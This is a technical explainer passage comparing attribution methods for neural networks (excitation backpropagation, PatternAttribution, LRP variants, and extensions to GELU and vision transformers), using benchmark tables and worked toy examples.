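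Large central objects are easy to hit, so "Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop" also reports scores for a difficult subset of images, in which the named objects cover less than a quarter of the area and at least one other category is present. The second condition partly tests whether the map depends on the class. If a method gave the same map for "dog" and "cat", its highest point could hit both only where the two animals overlap.

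These are the scores for GoogleNet, in percent:

| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| "Deconv" | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Class activation map | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Excitation backpropagation, plain | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
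| Excitation backpropagation, contrastive | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

A class activation map is the sum of the last convolutional layer's feature maps, each weighted by its connection to the class. The method works only for certain networks, including GoogleNet.

The plain version did about as well as the gradient here and worse on CNN-S, where it scored 73.7% on all VOC pictures, compared with 78.6% for the gradient. The contrastive version scored highest in every comparison, but on CNN-S it beat the gradient by only 0.1 points on all VOC pictures. LRP scored 68.1% in that test, slightly less than always pointing at the centre. Zhang and colleagues ran the LRP developers' software without stating which propagation rule they chose, so the score is weak evidence about LRP in general. They did not test LRP on VGG-16, because one map could take 30 seconds to compute.

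The label "Deconv" is misleading, because Zhang and colleagues used the improved version by Springenberg and colleagues, which is guided backpropagation. A later replication supports this reading. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, tested the two methods separately on the VOC pictures:

| Method | VGG-16, all | VGG-16, difficult | ResNet-50, all | ResNet-50, difficult |
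|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | 69.6 | 42.4 | 69.6 | 42.4 |
| Gradient | 76.3 | 56.9 | 72.3 | 56.8 |
| Deconvnet | 67.5 | 44.2 | 68.6 | 44.7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.9 | 53.0 | 77.2 | 59.4 |
| Excitation backpropagation, plain | 77.1 | 56.6 | 84.4 | 70.8 |
| Excitation backpropagation, contrastive | 79.9 | 66.5 | 90.7 | 82.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 74.0 | 90.4 | 82.3 |

Zhang and colleagues had reported 75.5% and 52.8% for "Deconv" on VGG-16, nearly the same as the scores for guided backpropagation. Deconvnet itself did no better on the full set than always choosing the centre of the image. The replication also included Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late layer by their average gradients. Grad-CAM clearly beat contrastive excitation backpropagation on VGG-16 and roughly matched it on ResNet-50.

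### How much comes from the contrast and the layer

Subtracting the map for the negated weights also improves guided backpropagation. On the difficult VOC pictures with GoogleNet, it raised that method's score from 49.4% to 67.7%, a larger gain than the 12 points it added to excitation backpropagation. The two guided backpropagation maps need separate backward passes, and Zhang and colleagues had to scale them to the same total before subtracting. The subtraction is useless for the gradient. Negating the weights only reverses the sign of every derivative, so the absolute values are the same and their difference is zero everywhere.

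The contrast depends on the division of probability at each unit. When Zhang and colleagues removed the denominator from the formula, the contrastive score fell from 72.3% to 41.6%, below that of the centre. Scaling the two finished maps to the same total raised it only to 58.1%.

The choice of layer complicates the comparison with the gradient. Zhang and colleagues computed the gradient at the pixels for their main results. They also tried intermediate layers of GoogleNet, and most made little difference. Near the top, however, the gradient and guided backpropagation no longer gave meaningful maps, because their maps do not use the activations of the layer at which they are computed. Contrastive excitation backpropagation lost only a little accuracy there.

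Rebuffi and colleagues found a larger effect on VGG-16. When they read each method at its best layer, the gradient scored 86.6% on all VOC pictures and contrastive excitation backpropagation scored 82.1%. On the difficult pictures, the two scored almost the same, at 66.4% and 67.0%. At least on this network, the gradient scored lower in the earlier comparisons largely because it was read at the pixels. On ResNet-50, the contrastive version still scored higher, at 90.7% to the gradient's 83.9%.

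### One point or the whole object

The pointing game uses only the highest point of a map. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) therefore proposes a harder version, which keeps the part of the map that contains a chosen percentage of its total value and measures localisation at several percentages.

In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, how well a method did depended heavily on the task. In another test, they drew a box around the brightest part of each GoogleNet map and compared it with a hand-drawn box around the main object in about 50,000 ImageNet pictures. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the hand-drawn box was at least half of the total area the two covered. The plain version had an error rate of 38.7%, compared with 41.6% for the gradient, 57.8% for LRP and 57.0% for the contrastive version. The contrastive version did badly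 because it usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough for the pointing game but makes the box too small.

Region size also affected which version's maps were better at locating the image regions that caption phrases refer to. Overall, the plain version's first choice was correct for 28.5% of phrases, and the contrastive version's for 26.2%. For small regions, the contrastive version was correct more often, at 21.2% compared with 15.0%.

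A map that misses the object in the pointing game can still explain the network's output correctly. In one picture, the map for "sink" was brightest on the tap, and in another the map for "skis" was brightest on the ski poles. Zhang and colleagues count both as failures, which they attribute to these objects often appearing together. But as with the brain tumour scans, the "sink" map would be right if the network relied on the tap. They interpreted a map for "father" in this way when it fell mostly on the child, taking it as a sign that the classifier, which they had trained on about six million stock photographs, associates fathers with the presence of a child.

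## PatternAttribution

PatternAttribution measures how each unit's inputs vary with its output across the training data, and uses this to choose among the many root points that deep Taylor decomposition allows. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues introduced it as PatternLRP in *PatternNet and PatternLRP Improving the interpretability of neural networks* (2017) and renamed it in their 2018 version. They built on a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues, who had warned neuroscientists not to read the weights of a linear model as a map of brain activity.

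### Weights that cancel noise

Unit 1 of the small network has weights (1, −1), input (2, 1) and output 1. Suppose that every picture it receives has the form

$$x = y\,(1, 0) + e\,(1, 1) ,$$

where *y* is the quantity the unit should detect and *e* is noise that affects both pixels equally. Kindermans and colleagues call *y*(1, 0) the signal, the part of the data that varies with the unit's output. They call *e*(1, 1) the distractor, the part that the unit's weights cancel. The direction of the signal, (1, 0), is the pattern.

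Pixel *x*₂ contains only noise, but the unit needs it to recover *y*. Since *x*₁ is *y* + *e* and *x*₂ is *e*, *x*₁ − *x*₂ is exactly *y*. Statisticians call an input like *x*₂ a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A physiological marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex, even if the disease is equally common in both sexes. A doctor who sees that sex influences the model may wrongly conclude that sex is linked to the disease.

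The weights therefore depend heavily on the distractor. If the noise affected *x*₂ twice as strongly as *x*₁, the weights would have to be (1, −0.5), although the signal would still be in *x*₁ alone. The signal can also move while the weights stay the same. Suppose the data have the form

$$x = y\,(0, -1) + e\,(1, 1) .$$

Now *x*₁ contains only noise and *x*₂ contains the noise minus *y*, but the weights (1, −1) still recover *y*. The picture (2, 1) fits both descriptions, with *y* = 1 in each case, *e* = 1 if the signal is in *x*₁, and *e* = 2 if it is in *x*₂.

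Kindermans and colleagues argue that relevance should go only to the signal, so the correct map multiplies each weight by the signal at that pixel. This gives (1, 0) if the signal is in *x*₁ and (0, 1) if it is in *x*₂. The weights and activations are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only them produces the same map for both.

| Rule | Map if the signal is in *x*₁ | Map if the signal is in *x*₂ |
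|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Deconvnet, guided backpropagation | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| z-rule | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| w²-rule | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| z+ rule | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| PatternAttribution | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

For a single linear unit, Deconvnet and guided backpropagation return the weights, which show how to extract the signal, not where it is. The z-rule treats the whole input as signal. If the signal is in *x*₁, the z-rule's map is the sum of (1, 0) from the signal and (1, −1) from the distractor. The distractor's two contributions cancel in the forward pass but remain in the map, and Kindermans and colleagues attribute the noisy look of z-rule maps to this. The z+ rule happens to give the right answer for this picture if the signal is in *x*₁, but for the picture (0, −1), where *y* = 1 and *e* = −1, it would give all the relevance to *x*₂.

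Whether the other rules have failed depends on what a map is for. A map of the pixels the unit relies on should include *x*₂, since setting that pixel to zero would raise the unit's output from 1 to 2. Wilming and colleagues accept that such maps can help with debugging, but they object to changing one pixel at a time. The noise moves both pixels together, so changing only one produces pictures unlike those the model was built for. PatternAttribution shows where the information that the unit extracts lies in the data, not which pixels affect the output.

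### Estimating the pattern

The signal must account for the unit's whole output and the distractor for none of it, but these two conditions leave infinitely many possible signals. Kindermans and colleagues add a third condition, that what remains after subtracting the signal must not be correlated with the output. If the signal is *a* times the output *y* = *w*ᵀ*x*, the covariance of *x* − *ay* with *y* must be zero for every input. Solving for *a* gives

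$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{\sigma_y^2} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x]\,w}{w^{T}\,\mathrm{cov}[x]\,w} ,$$

where σ²*ᵧ* is the variance of the output and cov[*x*] is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Each entry of *a* is the slope of a regression that predicts one input from the unit's output.

In the example, *y* and *e* are independent. If the signal is in *x*₁, the covariance with *y* is σ²*ᵧ* for *x*₁ and zero for *x*₂, so the pattern is (1, 0). If the signal is in *x*₂, the covariance is zero for *x*₁ and −σ²*ᵧ* for *x*₂, so the pattern is (0, −1). Multiplying each pattern by the weights (1, −1) gives the maps in the table. The products of weights and pattern entries always add up to 1, so an active unit passes down exactly the relevance it received.

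Haufe and colleagues had derived the same formula in a different way, and researchers also use it without neural networks. For example, *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses it to find which areas of the cortex contributed to the decisions of linear speech decoders.

### Separate patterns for active and inactive units

Because of the ReLU, a unit's weights need to cancel the distractor only in pictures that activate it. The signal may be somewhere else in the other pictures. Suppose *x*₁ brightens when *y* is positive and *x*₂ brightens when *y* is negative, with the same noise on both:

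$$x_1 = \max(y, 0) + e , \qquad x_2 = \max(-y, 0) + e .$$

The difference between the pixels is still *y*. If *y* is distributed symmetrically around zero, fitting one pattern to all the pictures gives (0.5, −0.5), which divides the relevance equally between the two pixels. But whenever the unit is active, the signal is in *x*₁ alone.

Kindermans and colleagues therefore use a two-component estimator, which has one pattern, *a*₊, for images that activate the unit and another, *a*₋, for images that do not. The estimated signal, *S*(*x*), is the unit's value before the ReLU, *y*, multiplied by the pattern that applies.

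Their formula for the active pattern is

$$a_+ = \frac{\mathbb{E}_+[x y] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}{w^{T}\,\mathbb{E}_+[x y] - w^{T}\,\mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]} ,$$

where E₊ is the average over pictures that activate the unit. The formula for *a*₋ is analogous. In the example, if the noise averages zero, *a*₊ is (1, 0) and *a*₋ is (0, −1). The backward pass uses only *a*₊, because inactive units pass nothing back. The other pattern is needed to judge the estimator, since without it the remainder would still reveal whether the unit had been active.

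Sixt and colleagues give a version of the formula with E₊[*y*], the average output over pictures that activate the unit, where the published one has E[*y*], the average over all pictures. The two versions can disagree if the distractor's average is not zero. Suppose the signal is in *x*₁, *y* is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and *e* averages 1. The published formula then gives *a*₊ = (2.5, 1.5) and the map (2.5, −1.5), whereas the version with E₊[*y*] gives the correct pattern, (1, 0). Kindermans and colleagues claim that the two-component estimator solves their linear example, in which the noise can have any average, but the published formula does so only if that average is zero. Distractors in hidden layers will often have a non-zero average, because activations there are never negative.

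### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Kindermans and colleagues propose two methods that use the same patterns. PatternNet replaces each weight with the corresponding entry of the pattern and otherwise runs ordinary backpropagation. PatternAttribution replaces the weight with the product of weight and pattern. In the notation of Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, the backward step through a linear layer is

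$$r \;\mapsto\; (W \odot A)^{T}\, r ,$$

where *r* is the relevance that arrives from above, *W* holds the weights and *A* holds the patterns. The relevance starts as the value of the logit. Inactive units block it, as they block the gradient, and there is no backward rectification, so negative relevance can pass through.

PatternNet estimates the signal and displays it in colour, while PatternAttribution shows how much each part of the signal contributes to the output. If the signal is in *x*₂, PatternNet gives (0, −1) for unit 1, because the unit's output rises as *x*₂ gets darker. PatternAttribution gives (0, 1), because all the relevance belongs to *x*₂. In deep Taylor decomposition terms, PatternAttribution uses the estimated distractor as the root point. This point is (1, 1) if the signal is in *x*₁ and (2, 2) if the signal is in *x*₂.

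To apply PatternAttribution to the whole small network, we need some data. Take four pictures with the signal in *x*₁, where *y* and *e* are each either 1 or −1:

| Picture | Outputs of units 1, 2 and 3 | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 0, 3) | 1 |
| (0, −1) | (1, 0, 0) | 4 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | −1 |
| (−2, −1) | (0, 2, 0) | 4 |

Four pictures are too few for separate active and inactive patterns, so we fit one pattern per unit. The pattern for the logit is (1/18, 2/9, −1/3). Multiplying it by the weights (4, 2, −1) gives the hidden units relevance of about (0.22, 0.44, 0.33) for the picture (2, 1). Unit 2 is inactive, so its 0.44 is not passed back to the inputs. Unit 1 sends its 0.22 to *x*₁. Unit 3 has the pattern (0.6, 0.4) and sends 0.20 to *x*₁ and 0.13 to *x*₂. The map is therefore about (0.42, 0.13).

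It adds up to 0.56 instead of the logit of 1, because the relevance given to unit 2 is lost. This cannot happen under the z+ rule, which gives inactive units no relevance. PatternAttribution also gives unit 3 positive relevance, although that unit lowers the logit by 3. Across the four pictures, unit 3 tends to have a low output when the logit is high, so its pattern entry is negative, like its weight, and the product of the two is positive. Its output is highest in the picture (2, 1), but this does not affect its share of the relevance.

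The activations affect the map only through which units are active, which positions max-pooling selects and how large the logit is. Two images with the same active units and pooling positions therefore receive the same map up to a scaling factor. The gradient also has this property, but gradient times input and the z-rule do not.

Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) ran into this problem with an earlier version of the method, in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*. Using the learned patterns directly would have given an explanation that did not depend on the picture, so they restricted each pattern to the active inputs and rescaled it. They tested this rule on handwritten digits with increasing amounts of noise, using a network with 200 hidden units. The z-rule's maps were crisp without noise but deteriorated as the noise increased, while the maps from the learned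 patterns changed much less. But the learned patterns often marked the black area beside a digit as more important than the digit itself. This can be reasonable, since filling the gap at the top of a 4 can turn it into a 9, but it's hard to judge by eye.

### Experiments on VGG-16

For the main experiments, Kindermans and colleagues used a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet. They fitted the patterns on half of the training images and reported results on the 50,000 validation images.

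They first tested the signal estimators one unit at a time, with the measure

$$\rho(S) = 1 - \max_v\, \mathrm{corr}\big(w^{T}x,\; v^{T}(x - S(x))\big) .$$

The measure ρ subtracts the estimated signal from the unit's input and finds the weighted sum of the remainder, with weights *v*, that best predicts the unit's output. A good estimator leaves a remainder that predicts the output poorly, which gives a higher ρ. The weights *v* were fitted on the half of the training images not used for the patterns.

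Kindermans and colleagues compared four estimators: random directions, the weight vector, a single linear pattern and the two-component estimator. Random directions removed almost none of the correlation. The weight vector removed some in the first layer, where the weights and patterns seem to be similar, but did little better than random directions in higher layers. Both learned estimators did much better in every layer. They performed about equally in all but one of the convolutional layers, and the two-component estimator was best in the fully connected layers. The paper plots these results as curves without listing the scores.

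The experiment is good evidence that weights in a deep network do not point in the direction of the signal, which undermines the idea that Deconvnet and guided backpropagation display the signal. It can't show that PatternAttribution is better than the z-rule, because the measure does not penalise treating the entire input as signal, as the z-rule does. Subtracting that estimate from the input leaves nothing that could predict the output. Kindermans and colleagues also left the z-rule's estimator out of the comparison.

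They did include it in a second experiment, which tested whole maps. They divided each picture into patches of 9 × 9 pixels, added up the relevance in each patch and ranked the patches. They then replaced the top patches with their average colour, up to 100 patches or about 16% of the picture, and tracked the probability of the class the network originally predicted. A better map should make this probability fall faster.

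From slowest to fastest, the order was:

| How the patches were ranked | Result |
|---|---|
| Random order | Slowest fall |
| Single linear pattern | Faster than random order, but poor |
| Weight vector (w²-rule) | Faster than the single pattern |
| Whole input as signal (z-rule) | Slightly faster than the weight vector |
| Two-component estimator (PatternAttribution) | Fastest, by a large margin |

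The two experiments gave conflicting results for the single linear pattern, which estimated the signal far better than the weight vector did but produced worse maps. Its weakness in the fully connected layers might explain the worse maps, since the computation of every map starts there, but the result also shows that a high ρ for individual units does not guarantee a good map. PatternAttribution's large lead is stronger evidence, although its competitors were weak. The test used the w²-rule in every layer, whereas Montavon and colleagues had intended it only for the pixels, and omitted the z+ rule and the composites that the developers of LRP recommend.

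Kindermans and colleagues also compared maps by eye. On one picture of a horn, the z-rule map was noisy, the single pattern gave a dense map with poor colours in the estimated signal, and the two-component estimator gave a crisp map. On six randomly chosen pictures, PatternNet produced images close to the originals without using backward rectification. They took this as a sign that it had captured the important directions in the data, but the resemblance is weak evidence, because guided backpropagation can reproduce a photograph even in a network with random weights.

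### Fitting costs and later tests

Fitting the patterns for VGG-16 took three to four hours on four graphics processors. Kindermans and colleagues consider this reasonable, since training such a network takes several days. Measuring ρ took longer, about 24 hours per estimator on one processor. Once the patterns exist, computing a map takes only one backward pass.

The need for training data may be a bigger drawback. Someone who downloads a trained classifier can compute its gradient or an LRP map immediately, but PatternAttribution needs representative data and a new fit for each network. iNNvestigate, the software library that Alber describes, includes PatternNet and PatternAttribution and has a separate step to fit them to the training data. Sixt and colleagues had only one set of pattern matrices when they tried to explain why PatternAttribution maps on VGG-16 depend so little on the later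 layers, and they list having only one set as a limitation of their argument.

Some researchers have used the methods on data other than images. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021), a case study in autism, uses PatternNet and PatternAttribution, among other methods, to explain networks that recognise emotions from electrical activity in the brain.

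Wilming and colleagues retested PatternNet and PatternAttribution on data in which they knew where the signal was. Their pictures had 8 × 8 pixels, with the signal in the two left corners, a distractor in the two upper corners and noise everywhere. They trained linear classifiers on 100 such data sets. PatternNet and PatternAttribution performed best among the methods that explain individual pictures, and they assigned little importance to the upper right corner, which contained no information about the class. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for benchmarking explanation methods, later adopted this design.

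This confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, but the classifiers had a single layer and the data followed the linear model that the pattern formula assumes. Wilming and colleagues also noticed that the maps for individual pictures closely matched the average map and barely resembled the pictures themselves. They suspected that the statistics of the training data dominated the maps. In a single-layer network without ReLUs, the rule necessarily gives every picture the same map up to scale. Maps can vary more in a deep network, since different pictures activate different units, but Wilming and colleagues point out that nobody had yet validated the methods on non-linear data with a known answer.

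A toy example from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) shows how a covariance can miss a non-linear signal. The three inputs are *x*₁ = *s*₁ + *d*, *x*₂ = *s*₂ − *d* and *x*₃ = *d*, where *s*₁, *s*₂ and the noise *d* are independent and have mean zero. The class depends on whether *s*₁ and *s*₂ have the same sign. The best classifier computes (*x*₁ − *x*₃)(*x*₂ + *x*₃), so it uses *x*₃ only to remove the noise. The gradient for *x*₃ is generally non-zero, as it is for a suppressor in a linear model. But a pattern fitted to this classifier's output would be zero for all three inputs, because none of them is correlated with the product *s*₁*s*₂.

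PatternAttribution fits a pattern to each unit rather than one to the whole classifier, but it still assumes that the signal in each unit's inputs is proportional to the unit's output. The 2025 paper proposes a successor for non-linear models, PatternLocal, which correctly gives *x*₃ zero importance in this example.

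## Inactive units and negative values under each rule

The six methods differ mainly in how they treat inactive units and negative numbers. The table compares their rules with the ordinary gradient and gives each rule's map for the picture (2, 1) in the small network, where the logit is 1.

| Rule | Inactive unit | Negative returning signal | Negative contribution | Negative activation | Conserves relevance? | Training data? | Small network |
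|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Mask blocks it | Passes it on | Ignores contributions | Ignores its value | No | No | (3, −5) |
| Deconvnet | Lets the signal through | Sets it to zero | Ignores contributions | Ignores its value | No | No | (2, −4) |
| Guided backpropagation | Mask blocks it | Sets it to zero | Ignores contributions | Ignores its value | No | No | (4, −4) |
| LRP, z-rule | Gets zero relevance | Passes it on | Keeps its sign | Uses the sign of the product | Yes, without biases | No | (6, −5) |
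| LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | Gets zero relevance | Passes it on | Gives it −1 times the unit's relevance | Uses the sign of the product | Only if units have contributions of both signs | No | (2.67, −2.67) |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | Gets zero relevance | Passes it on | Gives it nothing | Uses the sign of the product | Yes, without biases | No | (1, 0) |
| Deep Taylor | Gets zero relevance under z+ | None if the logit is positive | Gives it nothing under z+ | Needs the w²-rule or zᴮ-rule | Yes, without positive biases | No, except the min-max model | (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) or (0.8, 0.2) |
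| Excitation backpropagation | Gets zero probability | Only in the contrastive version | Gives it nothing | Shifts activations that have a lower limit | Yes, without positive biases | No | (1, 0) |
| PatternAttribution | Mask blocks it | Passes it on | Follows the learned pattern | Follows the learned pattern | No, the mask can lose relevance | Yes | (0.42, 0.13) |

### Masks and zero activations

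The gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution need an explicit mask to keep unit 2 out of the map, whereas LRP, the z+ rule and excitation backpropagation do not, because unit 2's activation is zero. Inactive units therefore do not affect the maps from methods based on the z+ rule, even though, as Sixt and colleagues note, these methods apply no ReLU mask.

A rule that relies on zero activations excludes inactive units only if they output exactly zero. This condition fails with the shift that excitation backpropagation uses for the hyperbolic tangent, and with most activation functions in newer networks.

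Descriptions of PatternAttribution differ on the mask. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, the renamed version of their PatternLRP paper, include it. With *M* for the mask, the backward step is

$$r_l = (W_l \odot A_l)^T M_l\, r_{l+1} .$$

Sixt and colleagues print the same formula without *M*. In the small network, leaving out this mask would let unit 2 pass its 0.44 to *x*₁, changing the map from (0.42, 0.13) to (0.87, 0.13). The new map adds up to the logit, but half of the value at *x*₁ comes from an inactive unit. In a network without max-pooling, leaving out the mask would also make the map the same for every image up to scale, because only the logit would still depend on the image. The omission may be confined to the printed formula, because they ran their experiments with iNNvestigate's implementation.

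### Positive products and positive weights

LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, the z+ rule and excitation backpropagation are often treated as one method. Alber gives a single formula for all three, but only for layers with positive inputs and outputs, such as the inner layers of VGG-16. This condition matters because LRP keeps positive products, max(0, *aw*), while the other two keep positive weights, *a* max(0, *w*). The two expressions are equal whenever the activation *a* is zero or positive.

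Even then, the maps can differ in scale and sign, because excitation backpropagation starts from 1 instead of the logit. Biases can also make them differ. A positive bias absorbs part of a unit's relevance under LRP, whereas excitation backpropagation leaves the bias out of the denominator and passes everything down.

With negative inputs, the rules divide relevance differently. Here a single unit without a bias receives the input (2, −1) and has relevance 1 to distribute:

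| Rule | Weights (1, −1) | Weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| z-rule | (2/3, 1/3) | (2, −1) |
| Positive products | (2/3, 1/3) | (1, 0) |
| Positive weights | (1, 0) | (2, −1) |
| w²-rule | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| zᴮ-rule, pixels between −2 and 2 | (4/7, 3/7) | (4/5, 1/5) |

For a unit with inputs (2, −1) and weights (1, −1), a rule that keeps only positive weights misses the second input's contribution of 1. With weights (1, 1), the same rule gives the inputs relevances of 2 and −1, which cannot be probabilities and violate Deep Taylor's requirement that relevance never be negative.

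Keeping only the positive weights can even reverse the explanation. For example, with input (1, −2, −3) and weights (1, 1, −1), the contributions are 1, −2 and 3, so the unit is active with a total of 2. The two positively weighted contributions sum to −1, and dividing them by that sum gives relevance shares of (−1, 2, 0). The second input gets positive relevance although it is the only one that lowers the total, and the third gets none although it raises the total most.

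Montavon et al. and Zhang et al. both assume non-negative inputs, so none of this contradicts them. The problem arises when the formula is applied to a layer with negative inputs.

### Where zero lies

Preprocessing usually subtracts an average from the pixel values, so a value of zero means an average colour rather than black. Any rule that multiplies by the pixel value gives such a pixel no relevance, however much the network depends on its colour.

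Changing which pixel value counts as zero can change the map without changing what the network computes. For example, subtracting 1.5 from both pixels of the picture (2, 1) gives (0.5, −0.5). Unit 1 still has an input of 1, because its weights (1, −1) cancel the shift. But the z-rule's multipliers for the unit change from (2, −1) to (0.5, 0.5), so pixel *x*₂'s contribution goes from negative to positive and now equals *x*₁'s. The multipliers for positive products change from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5).

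The zᴮ-rule avoids this because it measures each pixel from its lowest and highest possible values. If these limits shift along with the pixels, from −2 and 2 to −3.5 and 0.5, the multipliers stay at (0.8, 0.2). For a real classifier, the limits therefore have to be the darkest and brightest values after normalisation, not 0 and 255. The w²-rule and the three gradient-like rules don't use pixel values when they cross the first layer, so they don't change either. PatternAttribution's patterns also stay the same, because adding a constant to a pixel doesn't change its covariance with a unit's output.

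### Leaky ReLU and GELU

A leaky ReLU multiplies a negative input by a small slope instead of setting it to zero. With a slope of 0.1, unit 2 outputs −0.2 and lowers the logit from 1 to 0.6. The gradient's mask value for this unit is then 0.1, and the gradient becomes (2.8, −5). The z-rule gives (5.6, −5), which still equals gradient times input. The z-rule matches gradient times input because a leaky ReLU's output divided by its input equals its slope, as it does for an active ReLU.

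Rules that keep only positive contributions handle negative outputs less well. Suppose unit 2 had a weight of −2 to the logit instead of 2. Its output of −0.2 would then contribute +0.4, and LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 would give it positive relevance. But the unit would support the logit only because *x*₁ pushes it below zero. No input makes a positive contribution to the unit, so the rule cannot pass its relevance to any of them. The z-rule divides −2 by −2 and correctly assigns all of the relevance to *x*₁.

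Excitation backpropagation cannot shift a leaky ReLU's activations to make them non-negative, because the function has no lower limit. PatternAttribution would presumably also have to use its pattern for inactive units in the backward pass, since those units affect the output in a leaky ReLU network. Kindermans and colleagues analyze only ReLU networks.

The Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), common in newer networks, multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. Large positive inputs pass almost unchanged and large negative ones become almost zero, but for inputs in between, the output can fall to about −0.17.

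Bach and colleagues point out that once a unit's relevance is known, the way LRP divides it among the inputs does not depend on the activation function. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) accordingly passes relevance unchanged through GELU and other activation functions, which it calls the identity rule. However, Bach and colleagues justified this way of dividing relevance for functions that are zero at zero and always increase, and GELU decreases over part of its range.

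The identity rule also makes the z-rule differ from gradient times input. If relevance is written as an activation times a backward signal, the identity rule multiplies that signal by GELU's output divided by its input, whereas gradient times input uses GELU's derivative. For an input of 1, the ratio is 0.84 and the derivative is 1.08. For an input of −1, the ratio is 0.16 and the derivative is −0.08, so the two methods send back signals of opposite sign.

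Gibaru and Nyiri measured the difference on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network that uses GELU and layer normalisation. The rank correlation between the z-rule map and gradient times input was only 0.12. On ABPC, a pixel-removal measure where higher is better, the z-rule scored 0.216 and gradient times input scored 0.063. Part of this difference comes from layer normalisation, which they treat as a linear step by holding its standard deviation constant. Results that equate the two methods in ReLU networks therefore don't apply to this kind of network.

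### Vision transformers

A vision transformer splits an image into patches, represents each patch as a vector and repeatedly mixes the vectors through attention. In each attention step, the network computes from the image how much weight each patch gives to every other patch. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that this breaks conservation because the attention weights, unlike those of a linear layer, are not fixed. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector by its own mean and variance, also breaks conservation.

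A simplified normalisation, which divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, shows why. For the first output, 0.6, gradient times input gives (0.384, −0.384), which adds up to zero. The sum is zero for every vector because multiplying all the inputs by the same positive number leaves the output unchanged. Treating the length as a constant gives (0.6, 0), which adds up to the output but ignores the second input's effect on the length.

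Multiplying two quantities that both depend on the image causes the opposite problem. For 2 × 3 = 6, gradient times input assigns 6 to each factor, so the attributions add up to 12 instead of 6.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) extended LRP to attention in *AttnLRP* and tested it on language models and vision transformers. According to *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), AttnLRP passes relevance through layer normalisation unchanged, uses a Taylor expansion for the softmax that produces the attention weights, and splits the relevance of a product evenly between the two factors, so each factor in the example would get 3.

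For a softmax with input scores *x*ᵢ and outputs *s*ᵢ, a first-order expansion at the actual scores gives

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\Big(R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\Big) .$$

If the scores are (1, 0) and the first output has relevance 1, the scores receive relevances of about (0.27, 0), and the rest belongs to the constant term of the expansion. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the softmax unchanged but changes the relevances to about (0.54, −0.27), so the result depends on where zero is set, as it does for pixels.

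Conservative propagation (2022) and DAVE (2026) avoid this step. *Playing the network backward* reports that they hold the attention weights fixed and send relevance only to the content that the patches pass on. The resulting maps can show which content reached the output, but not why the network attended to it. Early implementations left out even more. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, they applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the small fully connected networks between them.

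AttnLRP has no published rules for hierarchical vision transformers, which merge neighbouring patches much as pooling does. Nishankar and colleagues extended it to these networks by using the plain gradient wherever a rule was missing. In five such networks, the relevance either fell to exactly zero in the deeper layers or grew several times over. The maps still located objects well, because a map that adds up to zero can have its highest point in the right place, so a good score in the pointing game would not have revealed the error.

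HiLRP sorts the operations in these networks into linear maps, products, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements, and gives each category one rule that conserves relevance. Nishankar and colleagues report that relevance stays bounded in the families where the simple extension failed, although some hybrids, such as MobileViT, need a further rule. They use the z+ rule where the network merges patches. The inputs there can be negative, so the result again depends on whether an implementation keeps positive products or positive weights.

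### What the software does

Two libraries can return different maps for methods with the same name. Alber warns that even a single method can give different results depending on how the software breaks the network into parts.

In the example code for iNNvestigate, guided backpropagation changes the backward step only for layers with a ReLU and uses the ordinary derivative for all others. On a network whose only activation is GELU, it would therefore return the plain gradient. The code for the z+ rule sets negative weights to zero and uses the zᴮ-rule for the pixels, which suits a network like VGG-16. The version for two-dimensional convolutions adds a bias to the denominator, but the version for all layer types leaves it out.

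In versions released up to 2024, the PyTorch libraries Zennit and Captum treat negative inputs differently. Zennit's ZPlus rule keeps the positive product of a negative input and a negative weight, while Captum's Alpha1_Beta0 rule sets negative weights to zero. For the input (2, −1) and weights (1, −1), Zennit divides the unit's relevance into shares of (2/3, 1/3) and Captum into (1, 0). Running a single unit with these numbers is a quick way to check which behavior an installed version has.

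Implementations of the alpha-beta rule also add a small constant to the denominators for positive and negative contributions. *Playing the network backward* describes this as common and cites Anders and colleagues, the developers of Zennit. The constant prevents division by zero when a unit has no negative contributions, but it does not restore conservation.

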